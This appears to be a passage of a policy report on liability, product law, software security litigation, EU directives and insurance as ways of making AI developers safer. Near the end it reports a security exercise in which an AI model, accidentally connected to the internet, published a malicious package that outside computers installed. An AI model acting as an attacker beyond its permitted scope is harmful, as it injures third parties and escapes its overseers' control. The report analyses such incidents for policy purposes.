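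Other studies have produced mixed results. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on non-economic damages reduce the use of care without generally harming patients. A hospital association funded the review, and many of the results behind that conclusion were null, meaning that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. The review acknowledges that such a result may mean that a law had no effect or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. For caesareans and other intensive obstetric procedures, it counted ten decreases, ten increases and 30 nulls. The increases include a later study by Frakes and Gruber, in which military doctors performed more caesareans on patients who could not sue, as Currie and MacLeod would predict.

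Needleman makes a similar criticism of an influential 2020 review that found little link between liability and quality. He points out that nearly all the tort reform studies in it estimated that care got worse when liability fell, though most of the estimates were not statistically significant. The criticism is fair, but it does not establish the size of the effect, and Needleman was arguing for a change to California's cap.

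In the most striking contrary result, Rubin and Shepherd linked state tort reforms between 1981 and 2000 to an estimated 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle accidents. Lower liability costs can make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them, and Courtemanche and Garuccio found that caps sometimes increase the number of doctors. Both explanations are plausible, but the total combines reforms with opposite effects. Reforms that let courts take account of a victim's own insurance were associated with more deaths.

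The content of the legal standard may matter more than the size of awards. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, by Frakes and Jena, used damage caps to estimate that liability had at most a modest effect on quality. The paper also examined states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national practice. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the higher standard improved care in areas where quality had been low and made no detectable difference where it was already high.

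### What suits do to new products

The implant study concerns a supplier that had not made the defective product. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 when its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in the implants. Each implant contained only a few cents' worth of DuPont's material, so no profit on that business could justify the legal risk. In January 1993 DuPont told customers it was changing its policy on supplying implant makers, and other large suppliers also withdrew.

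Galasso and Luo found the 36% fall in patents for implants such as heart valves and artificial hips, after excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the litigation. Inventors in the United States cut back more than foreign ones, who could buy from other suppliers, so a loss of interest among patients is unlikely to explain the fall. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. The lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year by a rough estimate, which does not subtract the harm some of them might have done.

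Suing the company that made the product has a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation over a type of device, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. The drop for their rivals was half as large. The effect did not spread to other types of device, patenting did not fall, and new products returned after the litigation ended.

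The new devices also appeared safer. A smaller share of their reported problems involved injury or death, and companies filed more patents on safety features during the litigation. The researchers did not know how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate an injury rate. The evidence still suggests that these suits changed the products themselves, in an industry that the FDA already regulated.

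### Is product liability worth its cost?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubt that liability makes many widely sold products safer. They argue that only safety improvements that would not have happened without liability should count as its benefits. If a car maker would have fixed a dangerous fuel tank anyway, because buyers would have avoided the car or a regulator would have ordered a recall, the repair is not a benefit of liability. They found that studies of several widely sold products had shown no measurable improvement in safety from product liability.

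They apply the same reasoning to compensation, since health insurance would have paid many of the victims' bills anyway. Liability can also raise a product's price to reflect its danger, which helps buyers who underestimate the risk, but legal costs can push the price too high. They weigh these benefits against legal expenses, which exceed what victims receive. If victims of a product receive $100 million a year, liability is worthwhile only if it provides more than $100 million in additional benefits.

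Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this evidence is far too thin to justify abolishing a body of law. They point out that accepting the argument would mean removing even ordinary negligence claims against the makers of widely sold products, and that few areas of law could pass such a demanding test. They also think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much. Their main objection is that a person wrongfully injured by a defective product should be able to hold its maker to account, whether or not the suit prevents future injuries.

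The Vioxx case gives some support to both sides. Merck sold a famous drug under federal supervision, yet neither buyers nor the FDA stopped it for more than four years after the first warning, because the company controlled much of the evidence. This supports Goldberg and Zipursky. But the prospect of lawsuits did not stop Merck either, and its shareholders lost several times the settlement when the share price fell, which supports Polinsky and Shavell's view that liability adds little in a regulated market. The 2024 study of medical devices is the best statistical evidence against that view, while the military study supports their concern about liability's cost.

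Polinsky and Shavell also limit their argument. They consider liability more useful where markets and regulation are weak, and still more useful when a company injures strangers. If an explosion at a chemical plant breaks the windows of nearby homes, the homeowners cannot punish the company by buying elsewhere, because they were never its customers.

### What carries over to AI developers

That limit matters for AI because no American statute requires a developer to prove to an agency that a model is safe before releasing it. The FDA can refuse a drug that its maker has not tested properly, but for most of what a frontier developer does, a lawsuit over a missing test would not duplicate any such review. Even by Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, then, liability has a larger role in AI than in medicines. That role is largest for people who never used the product, such as the victims at Tumbler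 Ridge or the owner of a server that an AI agent breaks into. Teenagers' use of chatbots is closer to the case Polinsky and Shavell had in mind, because parents and journalists notice the harm and can damage the company's sales.

Drug approval also produces evidence that AI plaintiffs lack. Merck's second trial needed only 2,600 people to show that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack or stroke. Suicide is far rarer, so a trial would need roughly 170,000 people in each group for a year to reliably detect a doubling of the rate, and no court could expect a family to run one. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could learn something similar by introducing a safeguard to some of them a few weeks before the rest, but, as Ramakrishnan warns, liability discourages such research.

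*Wyeth v. Levine* rested partly on the fact that a company can strengthen its own warning. AI developers have even more control, since they can change a model on their own servers within hours. If Congress created an approval system for models, it would have to choose between treating approval as a minimum standard that lawsuits can add to, as it did for drugs, and letting approval protect companies from lawsuits, as it did for some devices. This choice is related to the dispute over preempting state AI laws. Galasso and Luo found that after *Riegel*, litigation over the protected devices fell compared with litigation over other high-risk devices.

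The implant case is the clearest warning for AI. Galasso and Luo suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, because large companies supply general-purpose technology to many small start-ups that would go bankrupt if sued. A developer might stop selling model access to start-ups that build mental health apps if those apps earned it little revenue and led to many lawsuits. The comparison is imperfect because a model largely determines what a therapy chatbot tells its users, while DuPont's plastic did not determine how a jaw joint behaved. A blanket exemption like the one Congress gave implant suppliers would therefore protect the company best able to fix the problem.

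The vaccine programme would be hard to copy for AI for similar reasons. It works because doctors can list the likely injuries and a small tax on each dose can cover the compensation. Nobody has a comparable list for chatbots or AI agents, and a fund that paid the family of every user who died by suicide would mostly compensate families whose loss had nothing to do with AI.

Medicine's injury-reporting system would be easier to adapt, and it affects lawsuits. The FDA usually publishes reports of problems with devices, but from 1999 to 2019 it let companies send some reports on about 100 types of device to a database the public could not see. Galasso and Luo found that published reports made litigation more likely, while hidden ones did not. A public record of AI incidents would probably have a similar effect, because people harmed by an AI system could find out that others had reported the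 same failure.

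## Software security: what lawsuits and cyber insurance did and did not change

Software makers have paid far less for the harm their products cause than drug companies have. A flaw in a popular program can let criminals into the systems of thousands of companies at once, yet the victims seldom recover anything from the program's maker. Frontier developers also sell software, often to the same customers and under similar licences, so the rules that protected software makers may protect them too.

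### Four barriers to suing a software maker

The economic loss rule prevents a plaintiff from recovering purely financial losses in negligence. If a lorry's brakes fail and it hits a shop, the shop's owner can sue the manufacturer for the damaged wall. But a lorry owner who misses a delivery because the lorry won't start has to rely on the sales contract. In *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994), a trucking company lost about $473,000 of business when a disk drive failed and its computers were down for 34 hours. A federal appeals court rejected the company's tort claims because all its losses were of the kind that contracts are meant to deal with.

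Courts give two reasons for the rule. Business customers can negotiate over such risks, and liability for every knock-on loss would have no obvious limit. Only the second reason applies to people who had no contract to negotiate. Some states have relaxed the rule. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let a hospital group's employees sue it for negligence after thieves stole their personal data.

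Software licences usually disclaim most liability to customers who sue under the contract. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug in Timberline's bidding program made a builder's bid for work on a Seattle hospital $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited the builder's recovery to the licence fee.

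Data breach victims face a different problem, because a federal court will hear their case only if they have suffered a concrete injury. A hacker broke into the payroll company Ceridian in 2009 and may have seen the details of about 27,000 people. In *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011), an appeals court dismissed their suit because nobody had yet misused the data. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a risk of future harm cannot by itself support a claim for damages. Once a thief opens a credit card in their name, victims have a concrete injury, but by then they may be unable to prove which of several breaches caused it.

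Finally, a software maker can blame the attacker, or the customer who failed to install a patch. Attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free software component. Its developers had released a patch two months earlier, but Equifax had not installed it. Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million, while the developers paid nothing. American prosecutors later charged four Chinese military officers, whom no victim could realistically sue.

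A company that was supposed to keep data safe has a harder time blaming the attacker. Hackers stole from the hotel group Wyndham's customers three times in 2008 and 2009, and Wyndham argued that it was a victim too. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court ruled that a company can be responsible for a theft it should have foreseen. Lawsuits and regulators have therefore put much more pressure on companies that use insecure software than on those that write it.

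### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Because no attacker was involved and the losses were concrete, the lawsuits that followed mainly test whether the economic loss rule and the software licence limit recovery.

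Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights after a faulty CrowdStrike update and sued the company in a Georgia state court in October 2024, claiming about $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike argued that the economic loss rule barred Delta's tort claims. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove gross negligence. She relied on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer (Stempel, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, Reuters, 2025).

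Press reports disagreed about who had won. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stressed that the judge had removed claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. But the claim of gross negligence, which in Georgia means a lack of even slight care, survived. It is probably Delta's most valuable claim, because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any damages in the single-digit millions of dollars. If the cap were $5 million, Delta could recover at most 1% of what it says it lost.

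The cap affects some safeguards much more than others. If testing an update on one computer costs $1,000, the test is worthwhile for CrowdStrike whenever it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a $5 million payment, so the cap is a poor excuse for skipping it. But a safeguard that costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an outage by four percentage points would save Delta alone an expected $20 million a year, while reducing CrowdStrike's expected capped liability to Delta by only $200,000 a year.

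CrowdStrike can also blame Delta for its slow recovery. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that United Airlines was fully back online by July 22, but Delta's disruption lasted five days. According to Fortune (2024), CrowdStrike said its chief executive had offered help and received no answer, while Delta's chief executive complained that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice. Under Georgia law, a jury that found Delta 30% at fault for a $500 million loss would reduce its award to $350 million, and Delta would get nothing if the jury found it 50% at fault.

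The other disputes have moved the cost around without clearly sending it to CrowdStrike:

| Dispute | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Delta against CrowdStrike | Gross negligence claim allowed in May 2025, with no sign of a trial or settlement by early December 2026 |
| Shareholders against CrowdStrike | Dismissed |
| Passengers against Delta | Some previously dismissed claims revived in January 2026 |
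| United's insurer against United | Filed in July 2026 |

The shareholders failed to show that CrowdStrike had intended to defraud them, according to SecurityWeek. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that the passengers partly succeeded. Delta may therefore have to pay for the outage before it recovers anything from CrowdStrike.

In the newest case, Homesite, one of United's cyber insurers, is asking a federal court in Illinois to rule that it owes the airline nothing. United had to absorb the first $50 million of its loss before its cover applied (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). Homesite alleges that other companies have already compensated United for some of the loss, and that United is counting their payments towards the $50 million when it should subtract them from its claim. If that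 is right, United has recovered part of its loss, but the complaint doesn't establish that CrowdStrike paid any of it.

None of these suits prompted CrowdStrike's main changes. On July 24, 2024, five days after the outage, the company promised more testing, a gradual release of such updates and more control for customers over when they receive them. The first shareholder suit came six days later, and Delta sued only in October. CrowdStrike surely expected lawsuits, but it also had to persuade customers to keep a product that had just disrupted their businesses. Investors also reacted long before any court did, as they had with Merck and Vioxx. By early August, CrowdStrike's shares had lost more than a third of their value.

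### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Insurance could have given companies the incentive to improve security that lawsuits against software makers did not. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the cyber insurance industry to a 2002 California statute, the first in the country to require companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. The notices led to class actions, and companies bought insurance to cover those lawsuits. By 2015, a breach cost the average affected company $1.07 million in legal expenses, compared with $170,000 for sending the notices.

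The federal government had high hopes for cyber insurance. At a 2012 Department of Homeland Security meeting, many experts expected insurers to improve computer security as they had improved fire safety, by charging less to cover buildings with sprinklers. They thought insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, offer discounts for them and revise the terms every year, much faster than a regulator could.

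Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, argue that this largely failed. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, so insurers had poor data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old data misleading. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

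Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which can show that a company encrypts its data but not that it does so properly. A more thorough inspection would cost money and might drive the customer to a competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A $40,000 security upgrade that reduces the insurer's expected payments by $60,000 is worth making, but if the premium stays the same, the company pays for the upgrade and the insurer keeps the benefit.

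Lawsuits made the data problem worse. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack, and that these lawyers sometimes keep the findings out of the record so that plaintiffs cannot use them. An insurer may then be unable to learn from its own claims which safeguards were in place. Ramakrishnan fears that liability will encourage this kind of secrecy.

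The best evidence that cyber insurance did change security practice is multi-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries about cyberattacks with making it standard across industry. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, along with encryption and firewalls. A company that cannot buy insurance without multi-factor login has a strong reason to introduce it, even if it gets no discount.

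Insurers probably sped up the adoption of multi-factor login, particularly after the ransomware losses, when cover was scarce and customers had less choice. But New York's financial regulator also began requiring it for many banks and insurers in 2018, and the attacks themselves gave everyone else a reason to use it. The insurers' requirement also depended on applicants answering the form accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had said it used multi-factor login but had protected only its firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy, so Travelers avoided a claim, but it had discovered the weakness too late to prevent the attack.

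The evidence suggests that insurers can spread a safeguard when it is cheap, experts already trust it, and customers can report using it with a yes or no. Insurers have been much worse at judging how well a safeguard works in a particular company. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' controls.

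This applies fairly directly to AI. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 97% of organisations that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. An insurer could plausibly require such controls. It would have far more trouble judging whether a developer had tested a model's tendency to deceive its users, since experts don't agree on what a good test would be. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to learn from them.

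Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is weaker for companies that carry much of their own risk. United had to bear its first $50 million of losses, so it had good reason to prevent an outage however crudely its insurers set the premium. Lawsuits would still threaten a large AI developer in the same position. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer mandatory reporting, testing and audits. They point out that Congress did not pass a general law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, 20 years after California's statute.

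### Which barriers protect AI developers

The barriers give AI developers little protection when someone dies and a great deal when a customer loses money:

| Barrier | A chatbot user dies or is injured | An AI agent loses a business customer's money |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss rule | Does not apply | Usually applies |
| Licence terms | Usually ineffective | Usually effective, except for gross negligence or fraud |
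| Concrete injury | Plainly met | Met once the money is gone |
| Blaming someone else | The user, or a criminal | The customer, or an outsider who tricked the agent |

Courts generally do not let a seller disclaim liability for physical injury from a defective consumer product. So if ChatGPT counts as a product, the terms of service that OpenAI cites against the Raines are unlikely to defeat their product claims. Licence terms are even weaker against someone who never accepted them, such as Suzanne Adams.

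A retailer whose AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 coats instead of 100 might lose $400,000. Because the loss is purely financial, with no injury or property damage, the retailer has to sue under its contract. If the licence caps damages at the past year's fees, and the retailer paid $12,000, it recovers at most 3% of the loss. A large customer such as a bank or an airline might negotiate a higher cap, but a small shop generally has to accept the standard terms.

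Consumers could face similar losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026, that customers who give an AI agent their login details will be responsible for any money it loses. A customer who then sued the agent's developer would have to overcome both the economic loss rule and the licence. Strangers whose systems an agent breaks into are not bound by the licence, but the economic loss rule can also block their claims, as it might have blocked Hugging Face's.

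Developers therefore have a stronger legal incentive to prevent a chatbot from encouraging suicide than to prevent an agent from making expensive mistakes. Customers can partly correct this by choosing a more reliable agent, but not when the failure is rare and no buyer has seen it yet, as with the CrowdStrike outage.

### Europe's two liability directives

The European Union has settled by legislation whether software is a product, a question that Garcia's case left open in the United States. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The directive does not count information as a product, so courts will still have to separate a chatbot's design from what it says, as Judge Conway tried to do.

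For individuals, the directive removes two of the four barriers. A company cannot use its licence to exclude or limit this liability. It also does not owe less when an attacker exploited a flaw that made the product defective, though it may owe less if the victim failed to install a fix.

The directive leaves the economic loss rule largely intact. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Neither the retailer with 10,000 coats nor a consumer whose agent empties a bank account can recover their losses under these rules.

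The rules on evidence may help plaintiffs most, because many European countries have nothing like American discovery. A bereaved family would use them in this order:

1. The family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, for example the dead teenager's conversations with a chatbot.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as safety tests or the output of its age-prediction software, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets.
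3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It also does so if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the death.
4. If the developer complies but the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the death, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.

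The developer can rebut each presumption. The obvious-malfunction rule resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for AI agents, but it concerns defects rather than carelessness, so proof of reasonable care is not a defense.

In most countries, a developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence might appeal to the makers of models whose behaviour surprises even experts. But the directive's preamble, which guides courts in interpreting it, states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to reconcile the two. Under the directive, adding a safeguard later doesn't by itself make the earlier version defective, so developers face less of the legal risk that OpenAI took in California when it introduced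 parental controls.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. A correction changed the original wording, "after 9 December", according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The rules can also cover an older model if its developer changes it substantially after that date. They may cover a model that a company never sells once the company uses it commercially in the Union, which could close part of the gap Ramakrishnan sees in American law. It is unclear whether internal testing would count as commercial use.

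Each of the 27 member states has to write the directive into its own law, and most were late. Reed Smith's count from August 2026 was:

| Progress by August 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
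| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Delay matters because a directive does not directly bind private companies. A Spanish family could not rely on the new presumptions against OpenAI until Spain adopted its law, although Spanish courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

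The national laws will also differ. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, while Finland's does not allow fines to enforce disclosure. But Finland gives companies no defence for defects that science could not have detected.

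Europe's experience also suggests that rewriting liability law is slow. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, more than four years before it takes effect, and the first judgments under it will come later still.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive at the same time. It would have helped plaintiffs who had to prove fault under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The directive could have helped businesses as well as individuals, particularly in countries such as France, where negligence law compensates purely financial loss more readily. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

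The withdrawal is still controversial. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new AI liability rules in a parliamentary debate on October 22, 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development too, which would include incidents like OpenAI's in July. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules, although parts of it are not yet in force. The Act can require precautions and impose fines, but it does not compensate injured businesses, so it does not replace what the Commission withdrew. The Commission continues to defend its decision, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

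## Insurers' exclusion of AI risks

Liability insurance pays a company's damages and legal costs when somebody sues it. An insurer that expects to pay has a reason to demand safeguards before any lawsuit begins. Cyber insurers succeeded in requiring a few simple safeguards, such as multi-factor login. Many insurers are instead preparing to exclude AI risks from their coverage.

### How an insurer can demand safety in advance

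Insurance by itself makes a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. In the first section's example, a $2 million safeguard cut the chance of a $150 million harm from 3% to 1%. An uninsured developer would install it, but one with full cover at a fixed premium would gain nothing by doing so, because the insurer pays for the harm either way. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard they create.

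An insurer can lower the premium for a safeguard it can verify, and it can also leave part of the loss with the developer. If the developer had to pay the first $50 million, the safeguard would save it an expected $1 million, less than the safeguard costs. The developer's share would have to exceed $100 million before the safeguard paid for itself. Requiring the safeguard as a condition of cover and sending someone to inspect it is often simpler. Trout adds that insurers sometimes fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation of their customers.

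Fire insurance is the best precedent, and it shows that insurers' demands can become statutes. Underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and CSIS notes that state and local governments almost always adopt model codes like the association's as law.

The record on cars is less clear. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, link the safety institute that American car insurers founded in 1959 to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. But deaths per mile had already fallen by more than two-thirds between the 1920s and 1959, so most of the decline must have had other causes.

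### Why AI is hard to insure

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often losses occur. Suppose five developers have each operated for five years without a catastrophe. If each had an 11% chance of one every year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in that time. The record would also be consistent with an annual chance of one in a million. The fair premium on $1 billion of cover could therefore be between $1,000 and $110 million a year. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on one in aviation, to supply some of the missing data.

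The second problem is that many customers may suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and has less than a 1 in 500 chance of paying more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and a single fault in it causes all the losses, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. CSIS compares this risk to terrorism or a pandemic, which also prevent insurers from spreading losses across many customers as they usually do.

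Customers also know more than the insurer about how they use AI. If half of them have expected losses of $1 million and the other half $5 million, an insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge about $3 million. The lower-risk customers then have reason to leave, and the insurer has to raise the premium towards $5 million for those who stay. CSIS considers this lack of information the most fundamental obstacle, because insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards they describe exist. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, in which generative AI failed outright on three of nine standard criteria for an insurable risk: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses and the insurer's access to information.

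Insurers are also reacting to litigation. Testudo Global, which specialises in AI insurance, counted a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The figure is weak evidence about safety, because the starting number was tiny and the total includes copyright cases. But the rise gives insurers good reason to worry about policies they priced before ChatGPT existed.

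### What insurers have excluded since late 2025

Most business policies now in force do not mention AI, and insurers and customers generally agree that they cover it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, made its own exclusions for generative AI available. The main wordings differ greatly in what they remove:

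| Wording | What it excludes | If a shop's chatbot gives advice that injures a customer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's broad exclusion | Injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, if they arise from generative AI | No cover |
| ISO's narrow exclusion | Only claims such as defamation | The injury is still covered |
| ISO's products exclusion | Injury and damage from generative AI, in separate policies for products and completed work | No cover under that policy |
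| W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, in policies for directors and professionals | No cover if shareholders blame the directors |

The broad wording could exclude claims only loosely connected to AI. If a builder used a chatbot to help draft a plan and a wall later collapsed and injured people, the insurer could argue that the injuries arose from generative AI, even if an engineer had checked the plan.

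On April 23, 2026, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. These figures don't show how many policies contain an exclusion, because insurers can leave an approved exclusion out of a policy. Nobody appears to have published that count. State regulators mainly check that insurers are solvent and treat consumers fairly, so their approval does not mean they consider AI uninsurable.

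The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, such as a clinic with a chatbot for patients. These businesses buy standard policies and often need proof of insurance to win contracts. CSIS argues that many of them are effectively prohibited from doing anything they can't insure. This is plausible for a small clinic, but frontier developers have kept operating with insurance that covers far less than the amounts claimed against them.

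### What cover frontier developers have

OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance cover, according to CSIS, but one person told the *Financial Times* in October 2025 that the true amount was much lower. A $300 million limit would cover the earlier estimate of $200 million for 20 successful self-harm suits, but not the $500 million for 50. California forbids insurers to pay punitive damages, so OpenAI would have to pay those itself however much cover it bought.

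The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had considered self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for claims, and had discussed creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive makes the reserve more formal, but it brings in no outside money or inspection unless it buys cover from other insurers.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had copied. CSIS reports that the money comes from Anthropic's balance sheet, while Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports only that insurance did not fully cover the settlement. The case concerned copyright, but Anthropic would probably also have to pay most of a safety judgment of that size itself.

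Anthropic addressed far larger losses in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Anthropic also warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

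The four nonprofits that sued to stop more capable models, including Irreplaceable Education Fund, cite the same warning from page 53 of an amended filing dated November 10. Their complaint describes harm so great that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to underwrite it. They leave out the point about expertise. The omission matters because insurers could acquire expertise much more easily than they could raise enough money.

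Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly because investors can sue over an omission, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Its claim about capacity is realistic, however, because American property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion of capital, and they need it for hurricanes, car crashes and every other risk they cover.

Anthropic can afford ordinary lawsuits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, so another $1.5 billion settlement would take just over 1% of that. Anthropic has also committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power, nearly seven times its cash, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). These commitments presumably fall due over many years, but they mean that not all of the cash is available to compensate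 victims.

Insurers and developers may also disagree about what existing policies cover. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) describes a security exercise in which a configuration error connected Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to the live internet. The model published three versions of a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes that security companies ran all 15 to scan for such packages, so the harm was probably small. Cyber liability policies typically cover a company whose weak security lets an attacker in. It is less clear whether they cover a company whose own AI agent is the attacker, and an insurer might invoke an exclusion for deliberate acts even though no person intended the attack.

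### The new specialist policies

A few insurers have started to sell the cover that others are removing. CSIS reports that in June 2026 CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven types of policy. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool that screens mortgages and now insures how well the tool performs. Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI, and make the answers a condition of cover.

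The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties insurance to its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which combines audits with technical tests. Trout and colleagues describe how this can change a small company's practice. Business customers want assurance that an AI product is safe, so the vendor buys insurance, and to get it the vendor must adopt the safeguards the insurer requires. This credibly explains why a start-up might add a safeguard months before anyone sued, but Trout and colleagues all work for or advise AIUC, which sells the service.

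A company that sells both the standard and the insurance loses money if its standard is too lax, as long as it has to pay the claims itself. If it earns fees while another insurer pays the claims, it has more reason to certify generously.

Specialist policies are too small for frontier developers. CSIS puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, enough for at most five $10 million claims. Trout and colleagues admit that nobody yet has good risk models for frontier systems. No frontier developer appears to have said that it changed its safety practice because an insurer demanded it.

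### When insurers regulate well

Trout's article offers a more careful test than the historical analogies do. Insurance has to correct some failure that leaves companies taking too little care. Whether insurers succeed then depends on the policyholder, the type of risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. Frontier AI does well on the first test and badly on most of the others:

| Condition | What helps insurers | Frontier AI today |
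|---|---|---|
| A failure to correct | Companies take too little care without insurance | Clearly present for catastrophes, less so for faults that drive customers away |
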